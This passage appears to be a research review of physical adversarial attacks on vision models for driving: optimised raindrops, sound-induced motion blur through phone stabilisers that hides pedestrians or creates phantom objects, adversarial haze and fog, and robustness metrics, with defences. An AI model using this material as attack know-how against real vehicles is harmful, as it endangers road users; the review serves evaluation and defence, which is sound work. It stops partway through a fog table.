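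Testing an unoptimised pattern would help to separate these explanations, but Gao and colleagues did not do this on any of the three tasks. The omission is odd because the control is easy to run with their method, by drawing the latent vectors at random and rendering the pattern without the 300 optimisation steps.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Scale-Free and Task-Generic Attack*, later published the method as a conference paper.

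### Three other ways to model the lens

*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) paints fixed patterns of rain, snow and hail onto images. *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) searches for the best places to put blurred drops, which are meant to be printed on a transparent sticker for the lens. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator on photographs taken through wet glass.

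| Study | How a drop changes the image | What the attacker chooses | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Brightens it | Latent vectors, for each image | Detectors, instance segmenters, classifiers |
| Marchisio and colleagues | Replaces pixels with pale grey | Nothing | Classifiers only |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Blurs and bends it | Positions, for a whole class | Classifiers only |
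| Liu and colleagues | As learned from photographs | A vector of 64 numbers, for each image | Classifiers only |

**Fixed masks.** The fakeWeather masks require only the image size, not access to the model. This report does not count them as adversarial weather because nobody optimises them. Marchisio and colleagues drew them after looking at pictures of wet and snowy lenses. The rain mask, for example, has dense clusters of drops in the bottom corners, a large-scale feature that patch quilting cannot represent. The researchers applied the masks to 200 images from CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels wide, and measured the share that each model got wrong.

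| Model | Clean | Rain mask | Snow mask | Hail mask | Five optimised pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 25% | 72% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| ResNet-32 | 8% | 67% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79% |
| CapsNet | 20% | 36% | 30% | 63% | 36% |

The clean column, which comes from the full test set, matters because the published success rates include images that the models would have misclassified anyway. The snow mask's 30% success rate against CapsNet is only about 10 points above the model's usual error rate.

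The last column comes from an earlier attack that searches for a few pixels to recolour. The published recipe for the snow mask changes about 150 of the 1,024 pixels, but this does no more harm to ResNet-32 than changing five well-chosen ones. Still, unoptimised weather caused most of the errors that ResNet-32 made under the masks, so random drops might harm a detector too. The scale is crude, though, because one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes up as much of the picture's width as 64 pixels in Cityscapes.

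AdvRain, which simulates a sticker of raindrops on the lens, models the optics of a real drop more closely. It blurs the image inside each drop and adds a fish-eye distortion. To place the drops, it uses Grad-CAM to map the regions that most influence a classifier's decision, tries random positions within those regions, and keeps the ones that lower accuracy most. Because a sticker stays on the lens, one arrangement has to work for every image of a class, which is a more realistic requirement than fitting new drops to each image.

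With 20 drops of radius 10 pixels, covering at most 13% of the image, VGG-19's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 100% to 59%. With a radius of 15, it fell to 37%. With 40 small drops, the model still recognised 60% of parrots but only 4% of Walker hounds. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, many of which look alike. A road detector with a single class for cars has fewer similar classes to confuse, so these figures may overstate how often drops would make it choose the wrong class. They also don't measure how often the detector would miss an object.

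Guesmi and colleagues compared their optimised arrangement of drops with two unoptimised ones. A random arrangement lowered accuracy by 3 points, a poorly chosen one by 23, and the optimised one by 60. This is the clearest sign in any of the four studies that position matters, but it rests on single arrangements, and the gap between 3 and 23 points shows how much the result depends on luck. An average over a hundred random arrangements would be far more informative. All the results are simulated, and the paper reports no trial with a printed sticker. Guesmi and colleagues warn that a misaligned sticker or a different camera could weaken the attack.

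Liu and colleagues trained their GAN on 1,119 pairs of photographs of scenes with and without raindrops. The generator receives the clean image as well as the latent vector, so it can fit the drops to the scene behind them. Training also steers the generator towards drops that raise a classifier's loss. Liu and colleagues kept this influence weak because a stronger one made the drops more harmful but less like those in the photographs. By a standard statistical measure, the difference between the generated images and real raindrop photographs was only 2% larger than the difference between two halves of the real set.

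The attack then searches the latent vector, with up to 25 random starts and ten gradient steps from each. It fooled six classifiers on 84% to 91% of images. For models whose gradients are unavailable, Liu and colleagues skip the steps and draw random vectors until one works, which amounts to the stricter control of keeping the worst of many random draws. Four classifiers appear in both tests:

| Classifier | Random draws only | Gradient search |
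|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 53.9% | 91.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 47.6% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 58.8% | 88.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 52.4% | 89.5% |

The search adds 29 to 42 points, but random draws alone succeed on about half of the images. The comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because the search can render ten times as many candidates. On the other hand, even the random drops come from a generator that learned to make harmful ones.

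### Real drops on glass

Liu and colleagues also tested real water drops. They displayed images on a computer screen and filmed them through a sheet of wet glass, moving and turning the glass for five seconds per image. At least one frame misled the classifier for 54% of Chinese traffic signs, 59% of German ones and 92% of the general photographs in the NIPS-17 dataset.

These rates are a poor measure of how often a drop causes an error at any given moment, because one bad frame is enough for a whole clip to count as a failure. At 30 frames a second, a clip has 150 frames. If each frame failed independently with a probability of 0.5%, 53% of clips would contain a failure. Real frames are not independent, but the true rate per frame could still be far below the headline figure. Some of the 92% may also be unrelated to water, since that classifier's accuracy on clean images was 76% and the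 paper reports no run with dry glass.

As a defence, Liu and colleagues retrained the classifiers with adversarial raindrops on half of the training images. They then repeated both tests.

| Dataset | Generated drops, before → after | Real drops, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS-17 | 64.5% → 29.0% | 92% → 69% | 76.1% → 73.4% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 72.6% → 18.2% | 54% → 27% | 98.1% → 99.7% |
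| German traffic signs | 66.6% → 23.5% | 59% → 37% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

Training removed 55% to 75% of the failures under generated drops and 25% to 50% of those under real ones, so some of the protection carried over to real water. On traffic signs, training did not reduce performance in clear conditions. The paper does not include a classifier trained on ordinary raindrops, which might have given much of the same protection, as random snow did in the optical flow experiments.

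## Motion blur chosen to hide, create or relabel objects

Motion blur spreads the light already in a picture over neighbouring pixels when the camera or the scene moves while the shutter is open. An attacker can partly control it in the physical world, unlike raindrops. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to make a phone camera's image stabiliser blur pictures in a chosen way, and tested five detectors on simulated versions of that blur.

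### From a false motion reading to a blurred picture

A stabiliser normally reduces blur by measuring camera shake with an accelerometer and a gyroscope, then shifting the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture the opposite way. These motion sensors measure the movement of tiny masses inside them, and certain sounds can make the masses vibrate. The sensors then register motion when the camera is still, and the stabiliser's correction blurs the picture. Earlier research had shown that sound can manipulate such readings, so Ji and colleagues concentrated on which false readings would do the most damage.

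Their model has four parameters: false acceleration sideways, vertically and along the line of sight, and false rotation about that line. These produce three kinds of blur. In the table, f is the focal length, u the distance to the scene, T the exposure time, and r a pixel's distance from the centre of the image or of the rotation.

| Blur | False reading | How far a pixel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Acceleration a, sideways or vertical | f·a·T² / 2u, the same for every pixel |
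| Radial | Acceleration a, towards or away from the scene | r·a·T² / 2u |
| Rotational | Rotation at angular speed ω | r·ω·T |

In one test, Ji and colleagues induced a gyroscope reading of 0.5 radians per second. If that reading was for rotation around the camera's line of sight and the exposure lasted 1/30 of a second, the image would turn by about one degree. A point 600 pixels from the centre would smear over about 10 pixels, while the centre would stay sharp.

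The simulation follows each pixel p back along its path during the exposure, through points p₀ to pₙ, and averages the clear image x over them:

blurred(p) = [ x(p₀) + x(p₁) + … + x(pₙ) ] / (n + 1)

The search tunes only four numbers, so it cannot produce pixel noise disguised as motion blur. The attacker also cannot blur one pedestrian and leave the rest of the street sharp.

### A search without gradients

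Ji and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the detector and read its boxes, classes and confidence scores, but does not know its weights. Without gradients, the attacker has to try settings and compare the results. Testing ten values of each parameter in every combination would take 10,000 runs per image.

Bayesian optimisation usually needs far fewer trials. It fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the result of each untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries a setting that looks promising or is highly uncertain, adds the result and refits the model. This works well with four parameters, but no realistic number of trials would cover the space of the 262,000 numbers that describe a pattern of drops on a Cityscapes image.

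The program optimises a different objective for each type of attack. A hiding attack lowers the confidence score of one chosen object until it falls below the detection threshold. A creating attack raises the score of a box where the detector had found nothing, favouring boxes that overlap little with existing detections. An altering attack raises the score of a wrong class in a box that overlaps the real object as much as possible. All three objectives penalise heavy blur, and the search keeps the false readings within limits meant to reflect what sound can achieve.

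A car may drive into a pedestrian hidden by an attack, or brake for one that isn't there. Relabelling a truck as a car may change little, but relabelling a pedestrian as a bottle has nearly the same effect as hiding the pedestrian.

### Success rates on driving images

Ji and colleagues took 200 random images each from BDD100K and KITTI. They attacked three versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the detector from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The YOLO and Faster R-CNN models were trained on COCO rather than on road scenes. An attack counted as a success if the search found a blur that achieved the attack's goal. The table gives the success rates on BDD100K.

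| Detector | Hide | Create any object | Create a chosen class | Relabel as any class | Relabel as a chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 69.5% | 16.6% | 91.8% | 23.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 100% | 93.0% | 34.3% | 98.1% | 32.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 100% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 99.6% | 34.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 97.4% | 37.9% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Apollo | 100% | 91.2% | 40.2% | 67.0% | 16.6% |

Hiding succeeded for every detector and every class on both datasets. However, the objective concerns only the chosen object, so a blur that wipes out every detection in the picture also counts as a success. Because every detector failed, the results also cannot rank detectors or show whether a distant pedestrian disappears under less blur than a bus. Measuring the smallest blur that hides each object would allow these comparisons.

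Creating an object of a particular class was much harder, and the rates vary widely by class. These are again for BDD100K:

| Detector | Person | Car | Truck | Bus | Traffic light | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 12.0% | 57.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 13.5% | 1.0% |
| YOLOv4 | 42.5% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 34.5% | 2.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 57.5% | 90.5% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.0% | 88.7% | 19.6% | 30.9% | 20.1% | 3.1% |
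| Apollo | 47.4% | 79.9% | 18.0% | 15.5% | – | – |

Apollo's detector has no classes for traffic lights or stop signs, so its average in the first table looks worse than it is. On KITTI, phantom people were more common for all five detectors, with rates from 31% for YOLOv3 to 88.7% for Faster R-CNN.

Cars are probably easy to create because a smeared dark or bright shape on a road already resembles one, whereas a stop sign needs a specific colour and outline. YOLOv3 was the hardest detector to fool in this way, but it also found the fewest real objects in the clear images, 741 compared with 993 to 1,708 for the others. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from a tendency to report fewer objects of any kind.

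The altering attacks also worked best when the aim was to make an object look like a car to the detector. On BDD100K, they turned trucks into cars in 76% to 98% of attempts, depending on the detector, and people into cars in 75% to 90% for the four detectors whose rates Ji and colleagues list. Attempts to turn a road user, traffic light or stop sign into something outside the six classes succeeded at least 95% of the time against YOLOv4, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and 82% of the time against YOLOv3.

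### Why blur creates objects

A thin bright pole on a dark background might appear in a row of pixels as the brightness values 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, which makes the pole three times as wide and a third as bright. Two poles close together could merge into one shape. Edges that run along the direction of the blur stay fairly sharp while those across it fade, so the picture gains stripes and outlines that match nothing in the scene.

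Unlike motion blur, uniform haze doesn't move light from one place to another, so it rarely creates the outline of a new object. Mixing the same row half and half with a grey of 5 gives 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, which lowers the contrast but leaves the pole's position and width unchanged. The haze can still make a detector lose an object or confuse it with a similar one.

In preliminary tests by Ji and colleagues, YOLOv3 detected nothing in one part of a road scene. After a slight horizontal blur, it detected a person there with a confidence of 0.90. A heavy slanted blur made it detect a boat, and a heavy horizontal blur made it detect a car. In another image, rotational blur made it label a red car as a person with a confidence of 0.97. Both scores would pass most detection thresholds.

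### A phone in a moving car

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues mounted a Samsung S20 phone in a car, placed a speaker close to it and drove around a city at 20 to 30 km/h. In each of four scenes, they took a clear picture, computed a blur for each goal and recorded five seconds of video while the sound played. They then ran Faster R-CNN on the 150 frames of each video.

| Scene | Hide | Create | Relabel |
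|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | Person: 98.1% | Truck: 17.1% | Car as bus: 81.4% |
| Crossroad | Car: 100% | Bus: 75.7% | Car as boat: 54.4% |
| Tunnel | Car: 100% | Truck: 43.9% | Traffic light as person: 15.0% |
| Campus road | Car: 95.2% | Person: 37.9% | Car as person: 21.7% |

These percentages are shares of frames, so they are not comparable with the simulated rates, which measure how often the search succeeded at all. Each percentage comes from a single video, so the test covers 12 attacks rather than 1,800.

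At 25 km/h a car covers about 35 metres in five seconds, so the later frames differed from the image the program had used to compute the blur. Hiding objects still worked in nearly every frame, while the success rates for creating and altering them averaged 44% and 43%. One would expect this gap if hiding an object takes only enough blur, while creating one takes a particular blur on a particular scene. A recording of the same drives with the sound off would have shown how many objects the detector missed without it.

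Ji and colleagues attacked a phone rather than the built-in camera of a self-driving car, and they write that it is unclear which products are at risk. A later journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023), extends the attack to two networks that find lane markings. *TPatch* (2024) uses the same kind of blur to trigger a printed adversarial patch.

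### Optimised and ordinary blur

*Poltergeist* reports no success rate for random blur, only examples from preliminary tests with random settings, sorted into slight, medium and heavy. In one, a car's confidence score fell from 0.997 to 0.919 under slight blur, and the detector missed the car under medium blur. Hiding an object may therefore depend little on searching for specific blur settings.

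*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes ABBA, an earlier attack on classifiers. ABBA separates the main object from its background, shifts each in small steps and adds up the shifted copies. It uses gradients to choose how far and in which direction each part moves. It also tunes the weight of each copy, which amounts to varying how much light reaches the camera during the exposure. A real shutter doesn't allow that, so Guo and colleagues also tested a version with equal weights. The table shows the share of images that fooled each network, with all optimisation done on Inception v3.

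| Blur | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (transfer) | Inception-ResNet v2 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, not optimised | 34.7% | 22.7% | 18.4% |
| Motion optimised, equal weights | 36.4% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Motion and weights optimised (ABBA) | 65.3% | 31.1% | 30.0% |

With equal weights, optimised motion blur was hardly more harmful than ordinary Gaussian blur, which softens the picture evenly in all directions. Nearly all of ABBA's advantage came from the weights, which a camera cannot reproduce. The comparison is rough because the two blurs have different shapes and nobody matched their strength exactly.

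In a second experiment by Guo and colleagues, however, the choice of movement did matter. In a simulated neighbourhood with 70 cars, they moved a virtual camera along the computed path and averaged the pictures it took, which again gives equal weights. This blur fooled Inception v3 in 85.3% of cases, but three other networks in only 10% to 15%. If the blur had been harmful in itself, the other networks should have failed more often. Both experiments tested classifiers, and neither shows how much the search contributed to the phantom cars and people on BDD100K.

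### Low-pitched sound and a camera without a stabiliser

Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, tested whether sound can disturb a camera that has no stabiliser. They fixed a Logitech webcam to a speaker, pointed it at a monitor showing 100 COCO images and played tones of up to 200 Hz. They ran the YOLOv11 detector on the footage.

Most sound frequencies had little effect, but at 20–30 Hz and roughly 150–180 Hz the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence by more than 7%. This is probably because parts of the camera, perhaps its loosely held autofocus lens, resonate at these frequencies. The detector missed some objects, mislabelled others and reported a few that did not exist, including a person on an empty part of a road.

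The detection rate in this study is the share of the detector's reported objects that have a confidence of at least 0.5. Objects missing from the output are not counted, so the true loss in recall could be larger. However, the camera and speaker were bolted together, so the speaker shook the camera directly. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that low sounds could work from further away than ultrasound, but this setup did not test that. They did not fit the tones to each image, so the result is closer to ordinary blur than to an optimised attack. The images were not road scenes, and other cameras would resonate at different pitches, if at all.

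### From single frames to driving

In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether trackers can keep following people through a few blurred frames. Trackers are networks that follow each person from one video frame to the next. The researchers simulated acoustic blur, optimised it with gradients to disrupt a tracker's memory and applied it for three frames at a time. On the MOT17 videos of pedestrians, the main tracking score of five trackers fell by 6 to 14 points. In one example, a tracker had still not recovered the original identities 15 frames later. Confusing people's identities is less serious than missing a person, but the example shows that damage can outlast the blur. The researchers did not test random blur, and the videos were not filmed from cars.

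Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, measured how a blur attack affects driving itself. They used CARLA, a simulator in which each steering or braking decision changes what the cameras record next. Two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove a busy 1,130-metre route while the attack blurred their camera images. The attack did not alter the input from their lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

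The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Network | Frames blurred | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Transfuser | Every 11th | 36.0 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
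| Transfuser | Every 4th | 18.0 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Transfuser | All | 0.13 | 64.8% | 11 | 3 |
| Interfuser | None | 74.2 | 74.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Interfuser | Every 11th | 70.0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Interfuser | Every 4th | 26.1 | 74.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Interfuser | All | 1.5 | 9.2% | 2 | 1 |

*AD²*'s headline result is a drop in score of up to 99% across three kinds of attack: blur, faint noise that makes detectors report objects that aren't there, and coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. Blur alone cut Transfuser's score by 99.9% and Interfuser's by 98%. At their worst settings, the other two attacks were almost as harmful to Transfuser, reducing its score to 1.1 and 0.26. Interfuser never scored below 35 under the noise attack or below 12.6 under the stripes, so blur was clearly the most harmful attack on that network.

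With every fourth frame blurred, the combined penalties were 0.18 for Transfuser and 0.35 for Interfuser. Penalties are multiplied together, and given the number of offences, they can produce these values only if each network hit one pedestrian.

Sahu and colleagues measured how blur affects driving without tuning the blur to either network. They varied how often it occurred but not its strength, so it remains unclear how much blur a network could tolerate.

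The scores also come from one route and apparently from single runs, so they could vary a lot by chance. Three settings of the stripe attack raised Interfuser's score from 74 to 100 because the network finished a route on which it had previously run out of time. The difference between 74.2 and 70.0 in the table therefore means little, but the collapse under constant blur is too large to be explained by chance differences in traffic.

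### Blocking, detecting and removing the blur

Ji and colleagues suggest several defences but measure none of them. Manufacturers could shield the motion sensors from sound, filter their signals better or add a microphone to detect an attack. Software could sharpen the picture using only its pixels, and a car could check its cameras against lidar or radar. This last defence was available to both networks in CARLA but did not protect them from the attack.

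*Banshee* (2026), which uses sound to attack cameras on motorised mounts, discusses defences and their drawbacks. Shielding adds weight and cost, and a strong enough sound may still get through. Software could estimate the camera's motion from the images and compare it with the sensor readings. The two should disagree during an attack, but a skilled attacker might manipulate both. In the paper's tests, limiting how fast the mount can turn once an attack is detected reduced the attack's success rate.

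Heavy blur is easy to recognise. Sahu and colleagues trained a small network to compare three overlapping camera views over two successive frames, and it identified all 890 blurred examples in the test set without a false alarm. A simple measure of sharpness also caught all of them, with false alarms on 0.8% of the other images. The blur and the scenes came from the same simulator as the training data, and the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. Recognising the blur doesn't reveal the missing pedestrian, so the car still needs a safe response, such as stopping, which Sahu and colleagues leave to future work.

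Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues state that adversarial training is ineffective against acoustic blur, but they did not test it. Guo and colleagues had more encouraging results with a classifier, Inception-ResNet v2. When they added 200,000 ABBA images to its training data, its error rate on a standard set of motion-blurred photographs fell from 73.0% to 53.2%. The blur in those photographs was not optimised, so the result shows protection against ordinary motion blur rather than against a new attack. Training on ordinary blur might have worked as well.

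Guo and colleagues also tried to remove the blur with DeblurGANv2, a network that sharpens photographs. It cut ABBA's success rate on Inception v3 from 65.3% to 31.4%, and retraining it on ABBA images lowered the rate to 22.9%. But the retrained network was worse at removing motion blur with equal weights, which is the kind a real camera produces. Images with that blur fooled the classifier 26.4% of the time after the retrained network sharpened them, compared with 15.2% after the original network did.

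## Haze and fog: how much it takes before a detector fails

Haze fades everything in an image towards one pale colour, and distant objects fade the most. Two numbers can describe uniform fog, so a tester can try nearly every version and record how thick the fog must be before a detector fails. Haze that varies across the image gives an attacker far more freedom, but the published attacks that use it target models other than driving detectors.

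### The scattering equation

Programs that add haze to a clear image usually follow the atmospheric scattering equation:

I(p) = t(p) · J(p) + (1 − t(p)) · A, with t(p) = exp(−β · d(p))

J(p) is the colour of pixel p in the clear image, and I(p) is its colour in the haze. The transmission t(p) is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera. A is the atmospheric light, which is the colour of the haze. d(p) is the distance in metres to the object at that pixel, and the scattering coefficient β measures how thick the haze is.

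If two neighbouring pixels are at the same distance, A cancels out of the difference between them, so the haze multiplies their contrast by t. Visibility, V, is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, take as the least that a person can make out. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives

V = −ln(0.05) / β, or about 3 / β

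A β of 0.008 therefore means a visibility of about 375 metres. The table shows how much contrast remains at three distances.

| β | Visibility | Contrast left at 20 m | at 50 m | at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 375 m | 85% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.08 | 37.5 m | 20% | 2% | 0.03% |

The same fog can leave a nearby car clear but hide a distant pedestrian, so there is no single thickness at which a detector fails.

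### Two parameters or a hundred thousand

In uniform fog, an attacker can choose only β and the brightness of A, because the scene fixes the distances. If both can vary from pixel to pixel, the attacker can adjust about 100,000 numbers in a 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size for classifiers.

*AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tested both versions on image classifiers. A separate network estimated the distances in each photograph. The search started from β = 0.1 and A = 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and took ten gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss. In the varying version, the attack blurred the maps of β and A so that neighbouring pixels had similar haze, because the result otherwise looked like noise. The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier it targeted.

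| Classifier | Uniform haze, ImageNet | Varying haze, ImageNet | Uniform haze, NIPS-17 | Varying haze, NIPS-17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 3% | >99% | 6% | >99% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | >99% | 12% | >99% |
| Inception v3 | 8% | 96% | 15% | >99% |
| MobileNet v2 | 9% | >99% | 17% | >99% |

The uniform version is almost a control. The attack started from ordinary haze and searched for a more harmful version, so the ordinary haze probably did no more damage than these low figures indicate. Haze of roughly this strength therefore had little effect on the classifiers by itself, and nearly all the damage came from varying it across the image. It is less clear how much of that damage required optimisation, because Gao and colleagues did not test equally smooth haze with a random pattern.

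The attacks partly transferred to other models. Varying haze optimised against DenseNet-161 fooled the other three classifiers on 42% to 45% of ImageNet images, while varying haze optimised against Inception v3 fooled the others on 20% to 27%. Uniform haze fooled no classifier on more than 8% of images in these transfer tests.

AdvHaze sets β separately for each line of sight, and only the blurring keeps neighbouring values similar. Real fog can be patchy, so variation alone does not make the attack unrealistic, but a fog bank has a position in the street and affects every line of sight that passes through it. The distance estimates also have no fixed scale in metres, so AdvHaze's β values do not correspond to any particular visibility.

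### Optimised fog against steering and aerial images

Machiraju and Balasubramanian attacked networks that take a road image and output a steering angle. Their method, described in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), does not use the scattering equation. It uses CycleGAN, a pair of generators that learn from unpaired photographs to add fog to clear scenes and to remove it again. They added a term to the training loss that rewards fog for changing the steering. With s for the steering network and g for the fog generator, the loss is

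0.8 · (usual CycleGAN loss) + 0.2 · (0.5 − |s(g(x)) − s(x)|)

The second term falls as the fog moves the steering angle further from its clear-weather value. The attack aims for a change of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. It optimises the generator's weights once, over the whole training set, rather than searching for new fog for each image.

The researchers trained the generator on about 3,700 clear road images and 3,700 photographs of real fog around Zurich. They compared its output with fog from a generator trained without the extra term. Across two steering networks and two types of generator, the average difference between the predicted steering angles in the two kinds of fog ranged from 0.58 to 1.31 radians (33 to 75 degrees).

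That comparison with ordinary fog does not show how far ordinary fog alone turned the wheel, but the other published figures suggest it was a long way. For the AutoPilot network, adversarial fog caused an average deviation of 1.81 radians, and the average difference between adversarial and ordinary fog was 1.09 radians. If both figures come from the same images and generator, ordinary fog must have moved the angle by an average of at least 0.72 radians, or about 41 degrees.

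Machiraju and Balasubramanian then retrained both steering networks on adversarial fog. The deviation fell by about 90% for both networks, from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 radians for Comma AI. They again generated the test fog with their proposed method, not with a new attack on the retrained networks, and they did not train a control network on ordinary fog.

Two other attacks optimise haze or cloud in aerial images. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from a smooth random fog pattern and adjusts it with gradients to fool classifiers. *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (2023) tunes a cloud layer and the image's exposure to fool models that mark the most conspicuous object. The second is the closest to detection, but its target models output a map of pixels rather than boxes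 with classes and scores.

No published attack appears to optimise haze against a driving detector. Such an experiment would need few new tools, since the scattering equation is differentiable and KITTI includes distance measurements. The evidence on driving detectors comes from tests that thicken fog without optimising it to fool the detector.

### Raising the fog until the detector fails

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measure the weakest weather that makes a detector fail. They start with a clear image and raise the strength of the weather from 0% to 100% in steps of 2.5%. At each step they compare the detector's output with its output on the clear image. The detector fails when the class changes or the new box no longer overlaps the old one enough. The strength at that step is the image's first failure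 coefficient:

FFC(x) = the smallest strength i at which f(r(x, i)) no longer matches f(x)

The average over all test images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC), and a higher value means a more robust detector.

Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 60 dashcam images and 40 COCO images. The table gives the AFFC for each type of weather, with the standard deviation across images in brackets.

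| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.0% (18.4) | 62.1% (20.4) | 36.5% (17.8) |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1% (27.5) | 40.2% (23.9) | 15.1% (17.7) |
| YOLOv5s | 59.0% (26.1) | 39.4% (25.9) | 19.3% (23.3) |
| Detectron2 | 54.2% (25.1) | 40.4% (20.9) | 12.5% (20.1) |

Faster R-CNN, the oldest of the four designs, withstood the most before failing in all three. The two YOLO versions were almost equally robust, despite the years of development between them.

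Pettersen and Zhu read the 70% average for Faster R-CNN as a limit above which relying on the detector is dangerous, but an average is a poor safety limit. With a standard deviation of 18 points and a roughly bell-shaped spread, half the images would fail before 70% and about one in six before 52%. They acknowledge that a threshold should also account for the spread. A low percentile, such as the strength at which 5% of images have failed, would be more useful to a carmaker.

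The strengths also have no physical unit. The weather effects come from Automold, a library for altering road images. Albumentations' *RandomFog*, which derives from Automold according to the documentation of fastai's *icevision_RandomFog* (2024), draws fog as random translucent circles without accounting for distance. If Automold works the same way, 70% fog corresponds to no value of β, and a distant car fades no more than a near one. Pettersen and Zhu say that strengths need calibrating against visibility in metres and rainfall in millimetres per hour.

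The test also counts only the object that the detector recognises most confidently. In a street scene this is often a large, nearby car, so the detector can lose every pedestrian and still pass the test. Conversely, if a second car becomes the most confidently recognised object, the box changes and the test counts a failure, even though the detector still finds both cars.

### What a first failure leaves out

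Pettersen and Zhu define what counts as a failure and search for the mildest weather that causes one, whereas the attacks in earlier sections maximize the loss within a fixed limit on the weather. Because there is only one parameter, they can try every step without using gradients. The search is therefore worst-case in the sense that it finds the true minimum, to within the step size.

The result is a worst case only over strength, not over how the weather effect is arranged in the image. The study's two experiments used 57,400 images in total, which works out to one rendering per picture, condition and strength. Where a renderer places streaks or circles at random, each step therefore tests only one arrangement, and another might already have defeated the detector at a lower strength.

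Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether failure is monotonic, meaning that a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one. Suppose a detector fails at 20% and 22.5%, recovers at 25%, and then fails at every strength from 70% upwards. Its FFC is 20%, the same as that of a detector that fails at every strength from 20% upwards. The upward search has correctly found the first failure, but the score does not show how much of the range is unsafe.

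Binary search, which Pettersen and Zhu suggest if failure is monotonic, is faster but could go more seriously wrong. It tests the middle of the range and then discards half of it, so it needs about six runs instead of up to 41. In the example, the detector works at 50%, so the search would discard everything below that and eventually report 70%, missing the earlier failure.

Even the upward search can miss a failure that occurs only between two steps. Formal verification can rule out such failures by proving that a model's output stays correct for every value in a range. *DeepCert* (2021) uses both verification and testing to measure the effects of haze, blur and contrast changes, but it checks classifiers of traffic signs and small images, not detectors.

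In Pettersen and Zhu's curves, the detectors' average confidence dropped sharply between 0% and 2.5% snow, then gradually rose again as the snow got heavier. All four detectors dipped at the same point, so Pettersen and Zhu attribute the dip to the renderer. Some of the low AFFC values for snow may therefore reflect an abrupt change in the images at the first step rather than the effect of light snowfall. In rain, confidence dropped suddenly at about 40% and again at about 60%, while in fog it declined smoothly.

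Testing one condition at a time can also miss harmful combinations. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varies fog density and sun height together in the CARLA simulator. It reports that thick fog and low light, combined with heavier occlusion of objects, significantly degraded detection. A threshold measured on daytime images may therefore overstate how much fog a detector can tolerate at dusk.

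### How steadily detection falls

Halder and colleagues added fog and rain of known physical intensities to the 7,480 KITTI images. They rendered the fog using measured and estimated distances, and the rain by simulating individual drops. They then tested how six detectors handled cars and pedestrians in fog with visibility from 750 down to 30 metres and in rain from 1 to 200 millimetres per hour.

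Detection fell roughly linearly in fog but erratically in rain. This supports the assumption of steady failure for fog, at least on average, and counts against it for rain. However, visibility and β are inversely related, so a decline that is linear in one is curved in the other.

Results from a newer experiment can be checked against β. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) trained a YOLOv8-m detector on clear CARLA scenes and tested it on other scenes, each in a clear version and at three fog densities. These test scenes have labels for cars, vans and trucks but not for pedestrians.

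| Visibility | β | mAP (IoU 0.5) | mAP points lost per 0.01 of β | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 69.2 | – | 62.3% |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 56.1 | 7.3 | 55.8% |
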